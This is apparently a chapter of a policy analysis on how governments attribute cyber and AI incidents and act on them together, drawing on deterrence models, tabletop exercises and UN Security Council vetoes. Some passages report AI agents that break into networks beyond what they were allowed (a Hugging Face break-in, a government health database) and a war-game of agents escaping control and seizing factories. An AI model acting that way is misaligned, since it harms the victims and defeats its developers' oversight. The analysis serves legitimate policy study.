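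NATO practises identifying the cause of an incident together in Cyber Coalition, an annual exercise. The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* describes an edition with 29 allies, seven partner countries and about 1,300 participants, most of whom took part from their home countries. A national team might start with odd delays in satellite data or warnings from a power grid. To tell whether the cause is an accident, a crime or a hostile state's deniable campaign, the team needs intelligence from other countries. The organisers write the storylines so that no team can succeed alone.

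However, sharing evidence can lead every member to the same p and still leave them with different thresholds. The five states in the table already agreed on 0.6 and still divided. Shared evidence would help them only if it moved p above 0.8, or cleared the suspect by moving it below 0.2.

A shared file also spreads mistakes to every member that relies on it. Suppose the suspect is innocent and the evidence would mislead any one member with probability 0.2. If five members judge independently, all of them wrongly accuse the suspect about 0.03% of the time. If they all rely on one file, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single member, so agreement among governments that have read the same conclusion does not confirm it. A sensible compromise is probably to share the raw logs and have several national teams analyse them separately.

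### How one likely culprit gives cover to others

Potential attackers can anticipate how governments will reason. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically, with one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and it chooses whether to take it. The defender then observes a signal representing everything it can learn about the event, such as the systems hit, the servers used and the style of the code. It may retaliate against one or more suspects, or against nobody.

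A signal can mislead the defender in three ways:

- **A false alarm** suggests an attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
- **A detection failure** makes an attack look like normal business. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges.
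- **Misidentification** points to the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic came from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, each attacker weighs its gain from an attack against the risk of retaliation, which lowers its payoff by 1. The defender gains y if it retaliates against the guilty party. If it retaliates against an innocent one, it gets y − 1, a loss because y is less than 1. Setting b = y and c = 1 − y in the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 − y, the rule Baliga and colleagues derive for the defender.

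The defender's belief about each suspect depends on how well the signal fits that suspect and how often that suspect attacks. Suppose a signal fits two states equally well and there are no false alarms. If both states attack equally often, each is guilty with probability 0.5. If one attacks three times as often as the other, the probabilities are 0.75 for the notorious state and 0.25 for the quieter one. A defender that requires a probability of at least 0.7 to retaliate will then retaliate against the notorious state after every such signal, including when the quieter state was responsible. The quieter state can attack without fear of retaliation, so it attacks more.

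More aggression by one attacker therefore makes all the others more aggressive. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to each other. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face just as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In that equilibrium, inherently aggressive states hold back somewhat because they face more retaliation, and milder states attack more than their preferences alone would suggest.

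Wolitzky says in MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." If the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. An attacker can also plant evidence to encourage this mistake. In the model, the most attractive state to imitate is one that attacks often and is easy to detect and identify, because a signal pointing to such a state is especially convincing. US intelligence has reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East. China's reputation may also attract imitators, which Baliga and colleagues suspect is one reason the US government has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to Chinese addresses.

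The paper predates the AI incidents of 2026, but laboratory accidents count as false alarms in its scheme, since no government or criminal decided to attack. A defender that finds AI agents in its power grid now has to consider that a developer may have lost track of a test. That doubt makes the defender less willing to retaliate, which gives cover to states that attack on purpose. Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. On that reasoning, a developer that quickly admits an accident clears an innocent state of suspicion and also makes the next deliberate attack harder to pass off as an accident.

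### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better evidence often deters attackers, particularly if the defender detects attacks that it previously missed and can tell who carried them out. But Baliga and colleagues found exceptions, which are relevant to a coalition that hopes forensic work will settle its disagreements.

Their simplest example has the United States as defender and North Korea as the only attacker. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears three-quarters of the time when North Korea attacks and one-quarter of the time when it doesn't. The United States is willing to retaliate if North Korea is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees suspicious traffic.

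American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, the United States always retaliates. When they don't, its absence is evidence of North Korea's innocence, so the United States retaliates after only a third of the remaining signals. North Korea can now expect to escape retaliation more often, so it attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. If attacks do enough damage, the United States would have been better off without the discovery.

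The result requires North Korea to know roughly what the analysts can find, and an improvement in their abilities that stayed secret could only help. But the same reasoning applies to allies. After a few incidents in which a developer handed over transcripts, some governments may come to expect transcripts every time and no longer accept server logs that would once have convinced them.

In a second example, about detection, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which must be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but the signals it does receive are clear enough to act on. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for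 such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran can no longer be sure who is behind those that look Israeli either, and it stops retaliating for them too. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates.

AI could have a similar effect on real defenders. Defenders who use a model to read logs quickly may find many intrusions that human analysts would have missed, but be unable to tell whose agents were responsible. Each extra detection helps with containment because the victim can close the security hole, but a large number of ambiguous cases might make attribution harder.

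Baliga and colleagues also find that having a milder option for retaliation can weaken deterrence. A defender that has only a severe response will sometimes use it on moderately good evidence. If it also has a mild, less risky response, it may choose that instead, and attackers know this. Coalitions often look for a mild response that hesitant members can support, such as a statement of concern or the expulsion of a few diplomats. This could keep all five states in the earlier example together, but three of them would then forgo sanctions they would otherwise have imposed.

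A defender does better if it can commit in advance to when it will retaliate, but the best commitment is selective. In one of the paper's examples, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after either a strong or a middling signal. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one. The greater threat of retaliation after a strong signal deters so many attacks that a middling signal is then too likely to be a false alarm to justify retaliating. Even a government that could credibly threaten to respond harshly to every suspicious event would be making a mistake if it did so.

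### From one defender to a coalition

A single defender has one threshold, one set of evidence and no need to ask anyone's permission. A later model, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), lets the defender send signals about its ability to retaliate, but it too has only one defender, and it has only one attacker. Neither model covers a group of states that must decide together.

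With several defenders, each one's stakes depend on what the others do. In the example of five states at p = 0.6, if acting with A, B and C makes reprisals less of a danger and cuts D's possible loss by a third, D's threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.57 and it joins. But if D and E announce that they will keep trading with the suspect, the sanctions may achieve only half as much. C's threshold then rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and it drops out, leaving A and B. On the same evidence, either four of the states or only two can end up acting, depending on who speaks first and what the others expect. This is one reason to sound out allies privately before anyone takes a public position.

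A large coalition that insists on unanimity may also deter an attacker less than a small part of it could. Suppose a coalition can always identify the right culprit but retaliates only if every member is convinced, and each member has a 90% chance of being convinced. A coalition of five would then retaliate 59% of the time, and a coalition of 27 only 6% of the time. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker would strike if its gain exceeded 59% of the harm it would suffer from retaliation in the first case, but only 6% in the second. These rough figures assume that members judge separately and never act alone, though real alliances usually have at least one member that would.

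A coalition member may also be the attacker, or the home of the developer whose system caused the incident, which gives it a reason to claim the evidence is weak. Baliga and colleagues treat attackers and defenders as separate players and leave for later work the case where every player can be both. In that case, retaliation might spread because a state hit by mistake strikes back, or escalation might stop because that state cannot tell who hit it.

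Their model also leaves out the option of asking a suspect for help. The defender can only retaliate or do nothing, and it gains nothing from the suspect's cooperation. That may be a reasonable simplification for an ordinary cyberattack. But when an AI system is still spreading, the suspect's engineers may be the people best able to stop it, and this was central when officials and analysts played through such a crisis.

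### What happened in simulated crises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that had to advise the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. The organisers withheld the attack's origin from the players. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

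The players in every run tried to work out who was behind the attack, and what they wanted to do depended on the answer. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition, preferably one that included China. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

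This makes a false accusation more harmful than it was in the sanctions example. For state C, b and c are equal. If accusing an innocent China would also lose it help worth another b, its threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and it refuses to join at p = 0.6. An ally that expects to manage without Chinese help keeps its threshold of 0.50 and joins. The two could split this way even if they agreed on everything else, including the probability that China was responsible.

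The players also feared further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. In terms of the formula, a government that expects another attack soon sees a larger gain from acting against the right culprit, which lowers its threshold for acting. Allies that agree about the last attack may therefore still disagree about whether to act, because they differ on how likely another one is.

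Smith and colleagues also list the no-regret measures that players proposed: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The players were much less sure that the government could actually disable these machines, because nobody had a list of the systems most at risk and many might come from foreign manufacturers. A coalition could take measures like these without agreeing on who was to blame, but it would still need to know which systems to shut down and whom to contact.

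The exercise is good evidence that sensible people can favour incompatible responses to the same facts, but weaker evidence of how often governments would split. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without counting how many players favoured each option. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and one run had a single official among 12 people. The players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, which may have made them quicker to suspect a rogue system than a real committee would be. They also faced no voters or falling markets, and because they all played the same government, they had no allies with views of their own.

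The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that included a Chinese role. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference, so they had reasons to suspect both an accident and an opponent. One of them, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. However, someone in Washington standing in for a Chinese official can at best show what Americans expect China to do.

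*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three RAND exercises, held separately with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

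The officials had to decide whether to restrict threat intelligence to a few trusted partners or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. The unanimity calculation shows why this choice matters. Sharing with only a few partners protects sources, but everyone else has to judge separately, on whatever evidence they have. Sharing widely brings judgments closer together but risks telling an attacker what the investigators know. The players also found that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

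They also lost time at home because, without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the model's risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that government policy had failed. In a real coalition, the state that had backed such a company would have a larger c than its allies, and probably more of the relevant information. These difficulties did not come from a dispute over which state to blame, because the organisers had cast the attackers as criminals.

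An unknown origin is only one obstacle to collective action. In an exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, NATO teams struggled to coordinate even though they knew their opponent was Karti, a fictional state that was causing blackouts, flooding and a banking failure while spreading AI-generated propaganda. According to FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), the teams narrowly won but fell short of the coordination that a real crisis would require. Some participants joined from their home countries, and the time differences alone made a joint response difficult.

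Preparations that are useful under several explanations also appear outside cyber exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a RAND exercise on AI and biological threats, lists early warning and better biological surveillance among the proposed capabilities. A health ministry can use both whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and can fund them before it suspects anyone.

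More recent rehearsals have mostly not addressed the coalition problem. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The opponent's identity was part of the set-up. AI companies have also held rehearsals, but Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays that these were about how the American public and Washington might turn on them.

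Finance ministries may be the first to test several governments together. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that G7 finance ministers have approved exercises on cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October 2026, a day after the ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. Officials had not set a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The organisers could withhold the attack's origin and give each delegation slightly different evidence. Before any discussion, they could privately ask each minister how probable a suspected origin is and how high that probability must be before they would act. If the ministers then disagreed, the organisers could tell whether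 they needed better evidence or had different interests.

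## When the accused state or its protector has a vote

The UN Security Council can order every state to cooperate with an inquiry and impose sanctions on any of them, so a government hurt by a serious incident will probably take its case there. A resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). If one of those five is the suspect or protects the suspect, better evidence may change nothing, because that member can veto the resolution however likely guilt is.

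A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto opening an inquiry, renewing it, accepting its findings, or acting on them. Only discussion is exempt from the veto, because putting a matter on the agenda is a procedural decision that needs any nine votes. The powers that sponsored the UN Charter in 1945 insisted on keeping the veto over investigations because an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but members have seldom followed this rule. The rule also does not cover the accused state's allies or votes on enforcement.

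### Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors could already establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, and the new body's job was to identify who had used them. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

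In 2016 the investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and the militant group Islamic State for one mustard gas attack. The Council still renewed the mechanism that November, again unanimously. Russia and China first blocked action on the findings in February 2017, when they vetoed sanctions.

In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a town held by the opposition. On 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on the attack, the United States asked the Council to extend the mechanism for another year. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records 11 votes in favour, Russia and Bolivia against, and China and Kazakhstan abstaining. Russia had first proposed postponing the meeting until 7 November, but it lost that procedural vote, on which it had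 no veto, by 8 votes to 4.

Russia argued that the Council should read the report before deciding whether to renew the investigators' mandate. It also accused the United States of deciding in advance that Syria was guilty, since American forces had bombed a Syrian air base soon after the attack. The British ambassador replied that making the mandate depend on the report was itself political. Uruguay worried about another late renewal, because after the one in 2016 experienced staff had left and the mechanism had been out of action for months.

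The report blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh. Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial changes to the mechanism. On 16 November it vetoed another US draft, and a rival text from Bolivia also failed. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days, and the mandate expired that night. The proposal had 12 votes in favour, according to Equipo Nizkor's *Russia vetoes UNSC resolution on prolonging mandate of investigative mission in Syria* (2017).

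Some of Russia's criticism was reasonable. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun because of the danger, and even Egypt, which voted for the renewal in October, wanted them to visit sites. But Russia had said in October that the report should come out and be discussed before any extension, and it kept blocking the extension after the report came out. Thirty more days would have left time to negotiate reforms. Russia probably blocked the extension mainly because of the finding against its ally. In 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to let the organisation's staff name those responsible.

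### Flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. From the start, several governments suspected the pro-Russian separatists who were fighting Ukrainian troops in the area. Even so, the UN Security Council unanimously called for an international investigation within four days.

A year later, the five countries running a joint criminal investigation (Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine) proposed an international tribunal. On 29 July 2015, 11 Security Council members voted in favour, only Russia voted against, and Angola, China and Venezuela abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Tribunal for Malaysia Airlines Crash*. RFE/RL reported that the draft would have required every country to cooperate with the tribunal or face sanctions.

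*Flight MH17* (Sinelschikova, 2015) reports that Russia called the tribunal premature and questioned its impartiality. Supporters of the draft accused Russia of insulting the victims' families. The investigators had not yet charged anyone or published final conclusions, but a court is harder to dismiss as designed to convict a particular defendant if states set it up before there is one. Russia's complaint about impartiality was stronger, because the investigating team included Ukraine, a party to the conflict, but not Russia.

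The five countries promised to look for other routes, as Dolgov (2015), in *International Community Looks for 'Alternative Path' After Russia Vetoes MH17 Tribunal Plan*, relates. These led to three findings:

- In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence and acquitted a fourth. It also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-declared republic at the time.
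- In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the main treaty on civil aviation. It had never before decided such a dispute between states on its merits.
- In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of the aircraft.

Russia denies responsibility and has not handed over the convicted men. In September 2025 it appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice. The veto did not prevent legal attribution, but the first judgment took more than eight years and the findings against the Russian state almost eleven. Hospitals seeking compensation after an AI incident might tolerate such a delay, but findings that late would be useless to a government deciding whether to accept the suspect's offer of engineers.

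### The Cheonan

The South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Sweden to investigate (The Washington Times, 2010). In May they concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship.

South Korea took the case to the Council on 4 June. North Korea denied involvement and asked to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence, but South Korea refused. China, North Korea's main ally, called for restraint and said it would judge the facts for itself. President Barack Obama answered that restraint was different from "willful blindness".

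The United States and China negotiated for a month, according to *U.N. Council Condemns Korean Ship Attack* (Lauria, 2010), and nobody forced a vote. On 9 July the UN Security Council adopted a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all 15 members. The statement expressed "deep concern" in view of the inquiry's conclusion that North Korea was responsible, took note of North Korea's denial, and condemned the attack without naming an attacker (UN Security Council, 2010).

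Each side could interpret the statement in its own favor. The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* calls it "an endorsement of the findings", while the Associated Press (2010) pointed out that it did not identify who was responsible. North Korea also declared a diplomatic victory. The compromise gave the coalition a common text, which the sponsors of the Syrian and MH17 drafts never got, but it did not commit anyone to penalizing North Korea. That November, North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people, though a blunter statement might not have prevented the attack either.

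### Was it easier to agree before anyone was named?

The three cases give a mixed answer.

| Incident | What the Council agreed | What a member blocked | Had the investigators named a culprit by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | Creating the inquiry (2015) and renewing it (2016) | Sanctions (February 2017), then renewal (October and November 2017) | Yes, in 2016 |
| MH17 | A call for an investigation (2014) | A tribunal (2015) | No |
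| Cheonan | Condemning the attack (2010) | Naming the attacker | Yes, two months earlier |

Naming a culprit does not seem to be what turns consent into a veto. The Council did unanimously back both inquiries that it supported from the start before investigators had blamed anyone. But Russia accepted the 2016 renewal of the Syrian inquiry after investigators had blamed its ally, and it vetoed the MH17 tribunal before investigators had published a conclusion.

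The harm that the next decision could do to the suspect fits the record better. Suppose a veto damages a government's reputation by v, an unfavourable outcome would harm it by L, and it puts the probability of that outcome at q. It should block when qL is greater than v. With v = 1 and L = 4, it lets an inquiry go ahead as long as q is below 0.25. If early evidence raises q to 0.9, it blocks. It also blocks at q = 0.2 if the Council replaces the inquiry with a court that can jail people, raising L to 10. In Syria both q and L probably grew over time. In the MH17 case the move from an investigation to a tribunal with compulsory powers may have been enough to prompt a veto.

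Three cases can't prove this, especially since they are well known because someone blocked them. A proposal for an inquiry can also fail without a veto, as Russia's did in 2023 when it got only three votes for investigating the Nord Stream pipeline explosions. Still, the comparison suggests asking for a fact-finding mandate early and leaving penalties for a separate vote.

An inquiry with an end date is especially vulnerable at renewal, because it ends if the Council does nothing. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), the same count as for the Syrian mechanism in October 2017. If an inquiry instead continued until the Council voted to end it, a permanent member could use its veto to keep it going. Sanctions on Iran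 returned in 2025 under a similar rule, which restored them unless the Council decided otherwise, although Russia and China dispute that the rule was validly used. A permanent member that fears an inquiry would try to keep such a clause out of the original mandate.

Western states also use the veto this way. After the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling on it to comply. The vote was 11 to 1, with three abstentions, including Britain and France, which were unwilling either to defend their ally or to vote against it.

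### What the Council has done about AI

The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so the two governments most likely to face questions about an AI incident both have a veto in the UN Security Council. So far the Council has mostly talked. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counts 23 meetings on technology since 2016, nearly two-thirds of them informal. The first formal meeting on AI was in July 2023. By March 2026 the Council had agreed on just one text devoted to technology, an October 2024 statement on scientific developments. To reach agreement, members removed passages that would have encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports, passages that would have brought in outside experts, and a reference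 to anticipating new developments.

On 23 September 2026 France convened the first Security Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, among them both companies involved in July's break-in. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

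The permanent members disagreed on what should follow. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). China called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to work towards a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

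The Council has still less experience with individual cyber incidents. The nearest precedent is a large cyberattack on Georgia's courts, government and media in October 2019. Members discussed it behind closed doors the following March, under "any other business", and adopted nothing. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and Russia replied that nobody had given any evidence. Russia has since argued against holding such discussions at all because attribution is difficult. In 2024 it warned that "[u]ntil the problem of attribution is resolved", they might only produce more unproven accusations. The objection is partly fair, but the Council cannot help to resolve the attribution problem if it must wait for attribution before discussing an incident and a veto can stop it from investigating.

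China made a different objection at a 2024 meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, calling the subject "highly specialized and technical" and better suited to other forums. That is true of malware analysis, but whether to let foreign investigators into a data centre is a political decision, and the technical forums have no power to order such access.

### Where a block would fall in an AI incident

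In the example of the hospitals and power companies, nobody may know at first whose agents got into the networks. If the United States and China each think their own developers are probably innocent, both may accept an inquiry, and each may even hope that it will embarrass the other. Uncertainty about the origin could therefore make it easier to start an inquiry, though the opportunity might be short. The Council took four days to call for the MH17 investigation, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

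An AI inquiry may also expose more secrets than a plane crash investigation would. Investigators may need a laboratory's transcripts, security arrangements and unreleased models, which its government would not want a rival to see. Let s be the harm to the government from that exposure. The government now blocks the inquiry when qL + s is greater than v, so if s alone exceeds v, it vetoes even when it is certain that its developer did nothing. A coalition should therefore be careful about treating an American or Chinese veto as a sign of guilt.

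If the agents turned out to be American, the United States could probably accept a statement deploring the damage, much as China accepted one over the Cheonan, but it would be unlikely to accept compulsory access to a laboratory. Its allies might abstain, as Britain and France did in 1986, or prefer to settle the matter privately. China would have similar reasons to resist if one of its laboratories came under suspicion, but in that case more Western governments would be ready to force a vote.

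The Council is more likely to agree on containment. In 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state was accused of causing it. Security Council Report also notes that the Charter lets the Council order states to interrupt "means of communication", which some lawyers take to include digital networks. The five permanent members might use that power against a runaway AI system that threatened them all. But a dispute over blame could still delay action. While Washington was blaming Beijing for COVID-19, the two argued for more than three months over how a resolution calling for a ceasefire in the world's conflicts should refer to the World Health Organization, and the Council adopted it only in July 2020.

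Council members can prepare for an incident without everyone's agreement. Security Council Report recommends an informal expert group on technology, which a few members could start on their own, and closed dialogues in which the states involved in an incident answer questions. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also favours adapting existing tools. It says the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that there is no consensus among the permanent members for a new body on AI. An informal group could at least decide who briefs the Council in the first days after an incident, but it could not make a laboratory hand over its logs.

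### Bodies without a veto

The UN General Assembly is the most obvious alternative. When a veto stops the Council from acting, nine Council members can call the Assembly into an emergency session, and no permanent member can block the request. The Assembly can also set up its own investigative bodies. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create one that would collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. That body still exists, whereas the Council's mechanism lasted little more than two years. But the Assembly can only recommend action to states, so its investigators need a state's consent to enter its territory.

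The General Assembly can also be divided. On 25 November 2026, one of its committees approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, as the Assembly does, 58% voted in favour, less than the two-thirds required for recommendations on peace and security. An emergency might unite more states than a draft about governance, but a coalition could not count on getting the votes it needed.

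Smaller bodies can handle parts of an incident. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack in September, long after OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents were its own. The World Health Organization could help hospitals, and ICAO could hear a complaint if agents endangered aircraft. The G7 or the European Union can impose sanctions without Security Council approval, but a G7 response to an American accident would require the United States to act against its own company.

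Courts would be harder to use than they were after MH17. The Netherlands and Australia were able to bring Russia before ICAO, and the Netherlands was able to take it to the European Court of Human Rights, because Russia had joined the treaties that gave those bodies jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and neither has joined a treaty on AI that would let another state take it to court. A country whose hospitals were harmed would have to find another treaty that covered the damage, persuade the suspected state to accept a court's jurisdiction, or sue the developer.

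## When the suspected party holds the evidence

A court or an inquiry can only judge from the records it receives, and after an AI incident the suspect may hold most of the evidence. The developer has the transcripts and the test schedule, and its government may decide whether foreigners can see them. If either expects to be blamed because of these records, it has a reason to withhold them. Other governments may then take the refusal as a sign of guilt and say so publicly, which gives the suspect more to lose by cooperating.

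### How an accusation can backfire

A government that receives a request for records faces much the same choice as one deciding whether to veto an inquiry. Leaving secrets aside, it should refuse when qL, the expected harm from a finding of fault, is greater than v, the damage to its reputation from refusing. With q = 0.2, L = 4 and v = 1, qL is only 0.8, so it hands the records over.

Then another government publicly accuses it and threatens sanctions. Silence now looks worse, so v doubles to 2. But a finding of fault would also do more damage, so L triples to 12. Since qL is now 2.4, which is more than v, the accused government refuses. Public pressure helps only if it raises v by a larger factor than L.

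How strongly a refusal to share evidence suggests fault depends on how often innocent parties refuse. Suppose other governments put the probability of fault at 0.3 before they ask for the evidence, and a party at fault always refuses. If innocent parties refuse only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of fault to 0.68. If they refuse 80% of the time, because they have secrets to protect or resent the accusation, it rises only to 0.35. Two allies that would both join sanctions at a probability of 0.5 could therefore split because they disagree about how often innocent parties refuse. Accusations that make innocent parties more likely to refuse also make a refusal weaker evidence of fault, although the accusers may feel more certain.

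### Quarrels over blame in 2020

In 2020, arguments about blame for COVID-19 delayed joint action, and missing records have left the virus's origin unresolved ever since. Each problem made the other worse, but governments could have agreed on a ceasefire or paid for tests without knowing where the virus came from.

The G7 foreign ministers met by video on 25 March 2020 but issued no joint statement. A US draft called the disease "Wuhan Virus" throughout, according to BuzzFeed News, and the other ministers would not accept the name. *Coronavirus*, from the Associated Press, reports that US officials denied the ministers had ever planned a joint statement and pointed to a text the G7 finance ministers had published a day earlier, which used "Covid-19". The foreign ministers did agree on a set of priorities and actions. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said they had also all acknowledged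 that China had not been forthcoming early on. If he was right, the seven governments failed to publish a common text even though they shared much of the criticism behind the American wording.

The delay in the UN Security Council was longer. On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that medics could reach war zones, and no Council member fundamentally opposed the idea. But the United States at first insisted on "Wuhan virus" there too, according to Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), and it refused any mention of the World Health Organization (WHO). China would not accept any criticism of how it had handled the outbreak. In May, American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to accept an indirect reference to the WHO, but Washington rejected the deal. Some members wanted to force a vote to see whether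 either power would use its veto, but France and Tunisia, which were leading the talks, declined. The resolution of 1 July refers to the WHO only indirectly, by citing a General Assembly resolution that credits it.

The three-month delay probably did less harm than it seems. After the Council acted, only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, cited the resolution when offering to stop fighting, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Gowan (2020), in *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*, gives several reasons the ceasefire might have failed anyway. UN envoys couldn't travel to negotiate terms. In the Philippines, the army and communist rebels declared separate truces without coordinating them, and their patrols ran into each other. The disease also killed relatively few people of fighting age, so commanders had little reason to change their plans. The Council had fewer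 practical tools than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when UN peacekeepers were already in Liberia and the United States and China worked together. Still, the dispute over blame took up the weeks when armed groups were most interested in a ceasefire.

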